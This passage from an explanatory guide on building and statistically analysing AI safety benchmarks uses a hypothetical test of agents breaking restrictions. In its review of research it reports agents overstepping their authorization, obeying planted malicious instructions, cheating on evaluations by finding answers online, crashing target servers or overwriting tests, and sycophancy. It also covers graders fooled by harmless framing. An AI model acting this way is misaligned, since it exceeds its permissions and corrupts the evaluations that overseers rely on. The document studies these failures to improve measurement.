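In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark builders provide such evidence. They used a keyword search to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out papers that didn't fit, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 of the remaining 522. For each one, a reviewer recorded how the paper defined the property it measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its conclusions.

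Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the property they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks were especially likely to have contested definitions because they often try to measure properties such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the papers used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

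These percentages are less exact than they look. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which matters for safety because companies build many of their own tests. The general pattern is still convincing, because it takes little judgment to tell whether a paper contains a statistical test, and most papers had none.

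Bean and colleagues recommend that builders state what their definition excludes and separately measure any other skill the tasks require. OffLimits could do this by running the same 300 tasks without the restriction, which would show how many each model can finish. Applying their advice to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they judge it a generally valid test of school maths but want more clarity when people use its scores to support broader claims about logical reasoning.

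One check on validity is coverage, meaning whether the tasks represent the range of situations in which the property matters. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of safety benchmarks test only for risks their makers had defined in advance, though they describe their counts as indicative. Poor coverage can shift a score considerably. On 87 matched pairs of tasks in AuthorizationBench, agents overstepped in 17.6% of trials when someone had planted malicious instructions, but in 23.5% under ordinary pressures. A benchmark made up entirely of attacks would have produced only the lower, more reassuring figure. OffLimits contains no attacks, so its score doesn't cover how agents behave when attacked.

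Another check is agreement with other measures, which is called convergent validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should produce at least partly converging scores if they measure the same thing. Models that do badly on OffLimits should likewise tend to do badly on AuthorizationBench.

Li and colleagues compared how four safety benchmarks ranked twelve models and found little agreement, with a concordance of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The benchmarks cover different risks, so low agreement isn't strong evidence of a problem. Only two of them, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, test the same thing, which is whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. InjecAgent could hardly rank the models, because ten of the twelve scored exactly zero.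 Three of those ten, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, fell for every attack in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues consider this a real weakness because it appeared consistently across several simulated workplaces, but a fault in the test setup could be just as consistent.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and a separate test of whether models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round their safeguards). A valid benchmark should show this kind of agreement, since both tests concern willingness to do harmful things, but the study covered 19 models, so the true correlation could be much lower.

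The most useful check would be whether scores predict real events, but nobody has managed it. Li and colleagues report that benchmark results in their sample had not been validated against data on actual incidents. To try this with OffLimits, a team would need to know how often different models break restrictions in everyday use, and AI companies and their customers hold most of the records that could show this. AuthorizationBench bases its tasks on documented incidents, which makes the situations more plausible but can't show that a model with twice the score causes more trouble. The incidents that become public may also not be typical.

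### Whether safety scores merely track capability

A safety score should also be separable from measures of other properties, a requirement psychologists call discriminant validity. General capability is the main worry, because if more capable models automatically score better, a company can present an ordinary upgrade as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) named this practice and measured how many benchmarks make it possible.

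The researchers put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in a table, with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescaled each column to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. If B is the rescaled table and PC1 is the list of weights, the capability score of model *i* is the *i*th entry of B · PC1.

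For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between its scores and these capability scores. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. They reversed safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so a safety benchmark near that level was hard to distinguish from a capability test. They treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

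Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The correlation with capability was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and 0.81 for a version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether it avoids common misconceptions. But sycophancy, the habit of repeating whatever answer the user prefers, got worse as models became more capable (−0.67). A model may know what is right and still behave badly, which suggests that a benchmark of behaviour such as OffLimits is less likely to be closely tied to capability. Ren and colleagues warn against trusting such reasoning without measuring the correlation.

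The figure of one half also depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. The count included GPQA because researchers had used it in experiments on supervising advanced AI. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, so its correlation with capability is unsurprising. The models tested, including Llama 3 and Mixtral, are now old, so the individual correlations are best treated as historical results.

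Some risks rise with capability, and a good benchmark of them should show it. On WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, Ren and colleagues found correlations between capability and safety scores of −0.81 to −0.88. More capable models knew more that could help an attacker, so they got worse safety scores. Ren and colleagues accept that such a benchmark should show this pattern. They criticise benchmarks on which greater capability looks like greater safety. Even those benchmarks may measure a genuine safety property that improves as models do, in which case they think safety researchers should move on to problems that scaling won't solve.

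Later work makes the charge harder to apply. Wang and colleagues studied R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, and compared its scores with performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was 0.76 with R-Judge's headline metric but 0.16 with the share of harmless records that the model correctly recognised as harmless, although both metrics came from the same answers. The second correlation had been 0.85 when they had tested only nine models. R-Judge and AgentHarm scores also appeared to trade off among seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but not among 18 (0.02). When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

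So a team that can afford to test only seven or eight models shouldn't draw strong conclusions from such a correlation, whether it is positive or negative. AuthorizationBench found no correlation between how often agents overstepped and how many tasks they finished, but this result is uninformative because three of its four models finished about 95% of tasks, leaving little difference in skill to compare.

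### Rates, thresholds, human comparisons and indices

OffLimits reports a rate, as most safety benchmarks do. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of 210 benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of trials that pass or fail. A rate is easy to understand but doesn't show how serious each failure is. On OffLimits, deleting one draft email counts the same as wiping a customer database. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those included a principled reason for the boundaries between levels.

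A rate also doesn't show how many people are exposed. In their own small benchmark, Yu and colleagues tested how models respond to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios about suicide attempts resulting in injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Because far more teenagers use ChatGPT, the estimated number of such exchanges was about 46,200 a month for the OpenAI model and 2,300 for Anthropic's. These estimates are rough and rest partly on an assumed frequency of use, but the gap is so wide that the equal rates are a poor guide to the harm.

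A threshold turns the rate into a decision, such as whether to release a model. If a company promised to release only models that scored below 10% on OffLimits, it could release one with 147 violations in 1,500 trials but not one with 153, though chance alone could easily explain the difference. If the company announces only that a model passed, the public can't tell how close it came to failing. Calculating the rate can also involve a threshold. In the benchmark of outcome-driven violations, a panel of models grades the severity of each run, and the mildest misconduct doesn't count towards the headline figure.

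Human-relative scores give readers a familiar reference point. Suppose office workers, given the same 300 jobs, broke the restriction 6% of the time. The model's 12% would then be twice the human rate, which is more informative than 12% alone. But the comparison depends on who the workers were, how rushed they were and whether they knew someone was watching. Developers could truthfully claim human-level reliability for a later model that reached 6%, yet that model might do thousands of times as many jobs as any one worker. About a third of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a human baseline.

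A composite index combines several measures into one number, and can make very different models look alike. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) reports separate violation rates for rule-breaking, deception, discrimination and privacy. GLM-5 had rates of 2.7%, 7.0%, 0% and 41.7%, while GPT-5.4 had 3.5%, 14.3%, 1.0% and 33.0%. The simple average is about 13% for both. A hospital would want to see the privacy figures, which favour GPT-5.4, while a bank worried about deception might choose GLM-5.

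An index's formula can also give credit to a model that has none of the ability being measured. R-Judge's headline metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that this was higher than the scores of five of the 21 models they tested, even though those five could at least partly tell safe records from unsafe ones.

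## Writing the tasks and scoring the answers

After deciding what to measure, the OffLimits team has to write 300 tasks and a grader, and both will contain mistakes. Fixing a mistake in a template takes a lot of work once the team has copied the template hundreds of times, so it helps to start with a handful of tasks.

### From three tasks to three hundred

Anthropic advises benchmark builders to write one to five tasks, run a model on them and read the transcripts before writing any more. Builders often find at this point that the tasks are too easy or don't test what they intended.

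Suppose the OffLimits team starts with the coding project, the mailbox and the customer database. To write the tasks, the team has to decide details such as whether moving an email to the bin counts as deleting it. Running a model exposes faults in the harness, such as a mailbox tool that crashes after 20 messages. The team also reads the transcripts to find faults that don't show up in the scores. In the database task, the model breaks no restriction in five runs, but the transcripts show that it never had any reason to open the forbidden folder, so the result isn't evidence of restraint. The team rewrites the task so that opening the folder would be a shortcut, and runs it again. Anthropic says that refining an evaluation typically takes several such rounds.

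Next, people who know the work should review the tasks. For OffLimits, the reviewers might be a database administrator and an office manager, who would notice unrealistic jobs and instructions that a reasonable employee could read in two ways. At least one reviewer should be new to the project. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, point out that experts who write tasks leave out of the instructions critical context that they take for granted.

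A team can also have AI models look for defects before the experts start. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes BenchGuard, a tool that checked 50 complex tasks with five models for under $15. It found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, which people had already reviewed, and that benchmark's creators confirmed them. Experts still have to check what such a tool finds. BenchGuard's developers haven't yet extended it to interactive tasks like those in OffLimits.

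The team then asks people to do the tasks, with the same instructions, tools and simulated user as the model. This shows which tasks are impossible and gives a human violation rate to compare with the model's. If ten office workers each did 30 tasks, at 20 minutes a task, the baseline would take 100 hours. At $40 an hour that would cost $4,000, while 1,500 trials of one model at 40 cents each would cost $600. A small team could use a random third of the tasks for the baseline instead, but the result would be less certain. Even with all 300 tasks, a human rate of 6% would mean only 18 violations, and two careless workers could account for most of them. Where a benchmark tests specialist knowledge, Anthropic recommends comparing models with experts in that subject.

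It makes sense to write the other tasks only now. Each new batch needs its own small run, because writers who adapt a working template introduce new mistakes.

The team also needs practice tasks that don't count towards the score. If it adjusts the prompts and settings based on results from the final tasks, it will fit the harness to those tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which covers nine countries and the European Union, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. As a starting point, it suggests two to five tasks for exploring, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. Those shares suit a capability test, where evaluators try many prompts to get a model's best performance. OffLimits measures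 ordinary behaviour and needs little tuning, so its team writes 30 extra practice tasks, one for each scenario family, and keeps all 300 final tasks for the score.

### Tasks that pass or fail the wrong agents

A benchmark score will be too high if an agent can pass tasks without the skill being tested, and too low if the grader marks correct solutions wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions that together rule out both faults. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent solved the task.

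They assessed ten popular benchmarks of AI agents and found that seven did not meet the condition on tasks, seven did not meet the condition on outcomes, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. The table shows the errors they measured in five of the ten and in CVE-Bench, a benchmark they helped to repair.

| Benchmark | What agents do | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Serve airline and shop customers | Doing nothing passes the deliberately impossible tasks | A do-nothing agent scores 38% on the airline tasks |
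| SWE-Lancer | Add features to software | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Write code for graphics chips | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Use websites | The graders accept padded answers and some empty ones | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld | Operate a computer | Changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 browser tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |
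| CVE-Bench | Attack vulnerable web applications | The grader looked for a command in the log without checking that it had run, among other faults | 33 points too high |

The do-nothing agent in τ-bench beat a real agent based on GPT-4o, which had scored 35%.

Zhu and colleagues turned these lessons into a checklist. For tasks, they tell developers to specify tool versions, stop the test when an outside service fails, wipe the environment between trials, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and freeze the whole setup at release. They also recommend writing a program that solves each task, to prove that a solution exists, and investigating odd results in pilot runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, those may have a shortcut.

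The checks on grading depend on what the agent produces. A program that searches an answer for certain words must handle synonyms and negation, and it mustn't reward an agent for listing every possible answer. A program that inspects the environment afterwards should accept every legitimate end state and look for changes elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues also want developers to publish the data and the harness, estimate the effect of any faults they can't remove, and report baselines and statistical uncertainty.

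The OffLimits team could cover much of this with three scripted agents. The first finishes every job within the restriction, so it should score 100% for completion and 0% for violations. The second breaks every restriction in each of the ways the team has listed, so it should score 100% for violations. The third does nothing, so it should score 0% for both. Someone other than the grader's author should write these scripts. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of benchmarks in which models apply written rules, traced some errors to mistakes shared by the processes for producing and checking the reference answers.

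A loophole matters less if models rarely use it. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old test transcripts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Agents had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, usually by finding the answers online. The figure was at least 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, because agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. These rates are far below the worst cases in the table, but they are lower bounds, and a more capable model may find loopholes that earlier ones missed.

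### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

OpenAI carried out the largest published human audits of benchmark tasks, which were in software engineering. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and runs hidden tests on its fix. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers assigned to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

That review missed many flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the problem description didn't mention. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used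 any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies to the problems that o3 struggled with, where faults are likely to be concentrated. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. OpenAI looked only at problems the model tended to fail, so the audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong answers.

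OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 (27.4% of all public tasks), while engineers working five to a task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. This time the reviewers also looked for tests that let incomplete fixes through, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

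OpenAI has an interest in the result, since a faulty benchmark can make its models look worse than they are. It also used its own models in both audits. But its published examples are easy to check, and an outsider who audited the whole set reached a similar conclusion. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, the outsider's forum post, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. OpenAI's counts come to roughly 23–25% if we exclude tasks whose main fault is that they accept bad fixes.

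### Are safety benchmarks any better?

No published audit of safety benchmarks has had as much human review. In the broadest audit, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. They reported major faults in 42.2% of the 3,900 safety and alignment tasks, the highest share of any field, compared with 14.1% in coding. About half of the faults in the safety tasks concerned grading, such as unreliable model graders.

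The 42.2% figure is probably too high. On three benchmarks with already catalogued faults, between 41% and 58% of the tool's findings closely matched a known fault. Some of the other findings were real faults missing from the catalogues, so the tool's precision is higher than those percentages. However, none of the three was a safety benchmark. If half of the flagged safety tasks were sound, about a fifth of all the safety tasks would still have a major fault.

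Smaller studies suggest what these faults look like. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests a detector of alignment failures, lists eight benchmarks with defects that change the label an answer receives. One part of SycophancyEval is meant to test whether a model gives in to the user, but its label only records whether the answer was wrong, so a model that lacks the relevant knowledge looks sycophantic. There was a motive to find bad labels, because they excuse some of the detector's errors, but readers can confirm this defect from the label's definition alone.

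*ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent safety, had five of its authors review every label before release. They made 165 corrections to records of unsafe behaviour, mostly to the stated source of the risk or the type of failure, and rarely changed a label from safe to unsafe or back. This is encouraging for benchmarks that report only a violation rate, although the reviewers were checking their own team's work.

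Benchmark auditors also make mistakes. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) examined five widely used safety benchmarks and documented five kinds of failure in its own audit, including some that could arise during repairs. It covered only two models and 200 items, so it can't show how common such failures are.

### Programs, people and models as graders

A program that checks for an exact result is the best grader when the result is easy to specify. It costs almost nothing to run and gives the same grade every time. However, the OffLimits program would miss an agent that schedules a script to empty the mailbox overnight, unless somebody had listed that as a forbidden action. The International Network also warns that builders who want to automate grading can drift towards measuring whatever a machine can score, instead of what they set out to measure.

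A person reading the log would probably notice the scheduled script. But reading 1,500 transcripts at five minutes each would take 125 hours for a single model, and people disagree about borderline cases. Human graders are therefore more useful for checking a sample of the automatic verdicts than for grading every run.

Model graders can read every log and apply written criteria, which makes them attractive for scoring answers that a simple program can't, but their accuracy varies widely. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested graders on 596 responses that people had labelled as harmful or harmless. Three general-purpose models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4%, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless. The same answers could therefore get very different scores depending on the grader. Adding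 harmless framing around an unchanged harmful text reversed the model graders' verdicts 57% to 100% of the time.

A model grader may also refuse to assess harmful material. To reduce such refusals, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) used an uncensored model as the grader.

For OffLimits, the program should grade the listed actions, and a model should search the logs for violations that nobody listed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends giving the model a written decision procedure and comparing its labels with human labels on logs that were not used to write the procedure. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) provides a worked method with example code.

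### Correcting a score for grader error

Suppose the team hands all the scoring to a model grader, which flags 150 of one model's 1,500 runs. The grader catches 90% of true violations (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of innocent runs (its specificity). The flagged runs are a mixture of violations it caught and innocent runs it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

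Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With these numbers, the true rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.85, or 5.9%. The model committed about 88 violations, of which the grader caught 79. The other 71 flagged runs contained no violation. A grader that looks accurate can nearly double the measured violation rate because, when violations are rare, even a 5% error rate on the other runs produces many false alarms.

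Other graders err in the opposite direction. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its automated grading against 600 human-labelled examples and found that it flagged 2.3% of harmless responses but missed 23.6% of harmful ones. If that grader flagged 10% of responses, the true harmful rate would be 10.4%, because the errors would almost cancel out. If it flagged 30%, the true rate would be 37.4%.

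*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends correcting scores for precision, the share of flagged cases that are real. In the OffLimits example, precision is 79 out of 150, or 53%, which would lower the score to 5.3%. This correction removes the false alarms but leaves out the nine violations the grader missed. Precision also falls when violations become rarer, so the precision measured on one model may be badly wrong for a safer one.

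The formula can give a negative rate when violations are very rare. A grader that wrongly flags 5% of runs without violations should flag about 5% of a model's runs even if the model never breaks a restriction. If it flags 4%, the corrected rate is −1.2%. The team can then conclude only that the true rate is too low for this grader to measure.

### Measuring the grader's errors

To estimate the two error rates, people have to label a sample of runs without seeing the grader's verdict or the name of the model. Two people should label each run, with a third to settle disagreements. A simple random sample of 200 runs would contain only about 12 violations, too few to estimate how many the grader misses. Sampling flagged and cleared runs separately is more efficient.

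Suppose the labellers read all 150 flagged runs and a random 300 of the 1,350 cleared ones. They find 79 violations among the flagged runs and two among the cleared ones. Each cleared run in the sample stands for 4.5 cleared runs, so the grader probably missed nine violations in all, and its sensitivity is 79 / 88, or 90%. It cleared about 1,341 of the 1,412 runs without violations, so its specificity is 95%. Somebody who forgot to scale up the sample would calculate a sensitivity of 79 / 81, or 98%, and a specificity of 81%.

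The estimate of missed violations is based on only two cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about one missed violation to 32, which implies a sensitivity between 71% and 99% and a true violation rate for the model between about 5.3% and 7.4%. Labelling more of the cleared runs would narrow the interval.

The team doesn't need the formula for this model, because the labels already show 88 violations in 1,500 runs. The formula is useful when the team applies the same grader to other models without labelling hundreds of runs for each. That works only if the grader's errors are similar across models and tasks, and they may not be. In the *AI Security Leaderboard* results, the grader missed 33% of harmful responses in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity. The OffLimits team should therefore label at least a small sample from each new model, and from any scenario family that contributes a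 large share of the violations.

### What others need to repeat the test

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the initial public draft of its voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST calls the practices preliminary.

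The International Network's guide builds on that draft. It leaves tests of agents and of tendencies outside its scope, and OffLimits is both, but it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. Adapted to OffLimits, its advice on records means keeping:

- the version of the benchmark and the exact version of the code
- the model's version and the company that served it, since two providers can run the same model with different capabilities
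- the prompts, tools, step limit, sampling settings and reasoning effort
- whether the model's safeguards were on, and any attempts to get round them
- the number of runs per task and the method of combining them
- the grader's instructions and model version, and its agreement with human labels
- complete logs from the tested model and the grader, marked as practice or final runs
- the settings that the team tried and rejected, with its reasons

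Even with all of this, another team won't get exactly the same result. A model's output can still vary when its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero, partly because of how the provider batches requests. The other team should expect a similar violation rate rather than the same 180 violations. If its rate is far from 12%, it can check the logs to see whether the model or the grader behaved differently.

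## How many tasks and runs are needed, and what they cost

The number of tasks a benchmark needs depends on what the team wants to claim from the score. A few hundred are enough to estimate one model's violation rate to within about five points. Showing that one model is slightly safer than another can take more than a thousand, and ruling out a rare failure can take several thousand. The OffLimits team should work out the number before paying anyone to write tasks, which means guessing the violation rate in advance. To be cautious, it assumes 20% instead of the 12% in the earlier examples, because below 50% a higher rate requires more tasks for the same margin of error.

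### The margin of error on one score

Suppose one model attempts each of the 300 tasks once and commits 60 violations. Another 300 tasks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an endless supply of similar ones, and calculates how far the score is likely to be from the rate across all of them. For a violation rate p on n independent tasks:

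standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

With p = 0.20 and n = 300, the standard error is 2.3 points and the interval is ±4.5 points, or 15.5% to 24.5%. Halving the interval would take four times as many tasks. The interval covers only sampling error. Because the team wrote the tasks rather than drawing them at random, it doesn't account for kinds of restriction that nobody thought to include.

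These formulas are less reliable for small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model commits no violations at all, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 is:

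[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a pilot with two violations in ten tasks, the ordinary formula gives a confidence interval of −5% to 45%, though a violation rate can't be negative. The Wilson method gives 6% to 51%. With 300 tasks, the two methods differ by less than half a percentage point.

### Why similar tasks count for less

The 300 OffLimits tasks come in 30 families of 10 similar tasks. A model that deletes emails in one mailbox task will probably do so in others, so the tenth mailbox task adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

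design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective number of tasks = n / design effect

m is the number of tasks per family, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 300 tasks give only as much precision as 81 independent ones, and the interval widens from ±4.5 to ±8.7 points.

The correlation of 0.3 is a guess. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the correlation on two real benchmarks. It was about 0.74 for maths problems generated from the same template and about 0.04 for bug reports from the same software project. For OffLimits, 0.74 would give an interval of ±12.5 points and 0.04 would give ±5.3. Its correlation is probably in between, since tasks in the same family have more in common than two bugs in one project but aren't the same problem with new numbers. The correlation also depends on the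 model, so the team should estimate it for each model.

Writing more tasks for the same families barely narrows the interval. Going from 10 to 20 tasks per family would shrink it only from ±8.7 to ±8.3 points. Using 100 families of three tasks each would shrink it to ±5.7 with the same total of 300 tasks. The OffLimits team keeps its 30 families because each one needs its own simulated software, but a team that can add families easily should do so.

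Once the results are in, the team can calculate the standard error directly. If s is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and s̄ is the average, Miller's clustered formula is:

clustered standard error = √(standard error² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

The sum runs over every pair of different tasks in the same family and counts each pair twice. Miller found that including it made the standard error three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

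Such corrections need a reasonable number of families. Qiu tested a related method, which resamples whole families, on sets of 100 maths problems. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 93% of the time with 20 templates but 85% of the time with 10. With 10 templates, the ordinary interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. A team with few families can estimate ρ from earlier models' results on the same benchmark, or from a pilot, for which Qiu recommends at least 15 families.

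### Repeating tasks or writing new ones

A model may break a restriction in one run and respect it in the next. The variance of the results therefore has a between-task part, because some tasks are more tempting than others, and a within-task part, because runs of the same task differ. With K runs per task, and ignoring families for the moment:

standard error = √((between-task variance + within-task variance / K) / n)

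Suppose the between-task variance is 0.10 and the within-task variance is 0.06. They add up to 0.16, which is p × (1 − p) when the rate p is 20%.

| Design | Runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, one run each | 300 | ±4.5 points |
| 300 tasks, five runs each | 1,500 | ±3.8 points |
| 300 tasks, unlimited runs | No limit | ±3.6 points |
| 600 tasks, one run each | 600 | ±3.2 points |

For a given number of runs, new tasks are clearly better than repeats, because no number of repeats can reduce the between-task variance.

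Families make repeats even less useful. If F is the number of families, and the between-task variance consists of 0.048 between families and 0.052 between tasks in the same family, the formula becomes:

standard error = √(family variance / F + task variance / n + within-task variance / (n × K))

Five runs per task now reduce the interval only from ±8.7 to ±8.3 points. The 12% score in the earlier examples came from 1,500 trials. Treating them as independent, a mistake Miller warns against, would give an interval of ±1.6 points. If the variance splits in the same proportions, the correct interval is about ±6.8 points, so the model's rate on tasks of this kind could be anywhere from 5% to 19%.

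Repeats are much more valuable when the claim concerns only these 300 tasks. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report published by NIST, distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. For the fixed set, only the within-task variance matters:

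standard error on these tasks = √(within-task variance / (n × K))

At a violation rate of 20%, five runs per task give ±1.2 points. A developer can use this narrow interval to check whether an update has made a model worse on the same test, but a claim that the model breaks restrictions at this rate in similar jobs needs the wide interval. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

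Keller and colleagues also show how to estimate these quantities together with a generalized linear mixed model. For OffLimits, the model could take this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = average + model effect + family effect + task effect

In tests on 22 language models and three benchmarks, this approach often gave narrower intervals than simple averages. It can also help identify faulty tasks, whose estimated difficulty looks odd. But it relies on more assumptions, so a small team may prefer the simpler formulas.

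To find out how much repeats would help, the team can run a pilot with several runs per task. If pᵢ is the violation rate on task i:

within-task variance = average over tasks of K/(K − 1) × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

A task with one violation in five runs contributes 0.20, and a task with none or five contributes nothing. Published benchmarks differ a lot in how much scores vary between runs of the same task. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), which times agents that operate a computer, GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 tasks five times each. It earned full credit every time on 42 of them and never on six, so repeats added very little. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim and 0.10 on a later attempt at it.

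Scores can vary from run to run even on a benchmark with hundreds of tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that single-run scores on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across 60,000 attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran six agent set-ups ten times each on that benchmark, warns that many published improvements are no larger than this variation. A power analysis cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that it takes about 9 runs of such a benchmark to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

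Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make every run come out the same. A model that breaks a restriction in 60% of runs might then break it every time, which would turn within-task variance into between-task variance that repeated runs can't reduce. The team would also be measuring the model at a setting its users may not have.

### Comparing two models

Suppose the team wants to show that a model with a 20% violation rate is safer than one with 25%. It accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point gap. If d is the gap, the number of independent tasks is:

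n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

If each model gets its own tasks, V is the sum of the two variances:

V = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) = 0.16 + 0.1875 = 0.3475

This comes to about 1,090 tasks per model. Giving both models the same tasks is more efficient, because a task that tempts one model often tempts the other. If their results have a correlation r of 0.5:

V = 0.3475 − 2r × √(0.16 × 0.1875) = 0.174

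The team now needs about 550 tasks. This smaller number is enough only if the team analyses the difference between the models task by task. Others can do the same analysis only if the team publishes the results for each task.

Repeats help much more here than they do with a single score. Using the same tasks already removes much of the between-task variance, so most of what remains is variation between runs. Miller's formula for K runs per task is:

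V = ω² + (σ₁² + σ₂²) / K

In this formula σ₁² and σ₂² are the two within-task variances, and ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference between the models' true violation rates. If each model's variance splits in the same proportions as before, ω² is 0.044 and the within-task variances add up to 0.130. Five runs per task would then reduce the number of tasks needed from 550 to about 220. This is probably the best reason for OffLimits to run every task five times.

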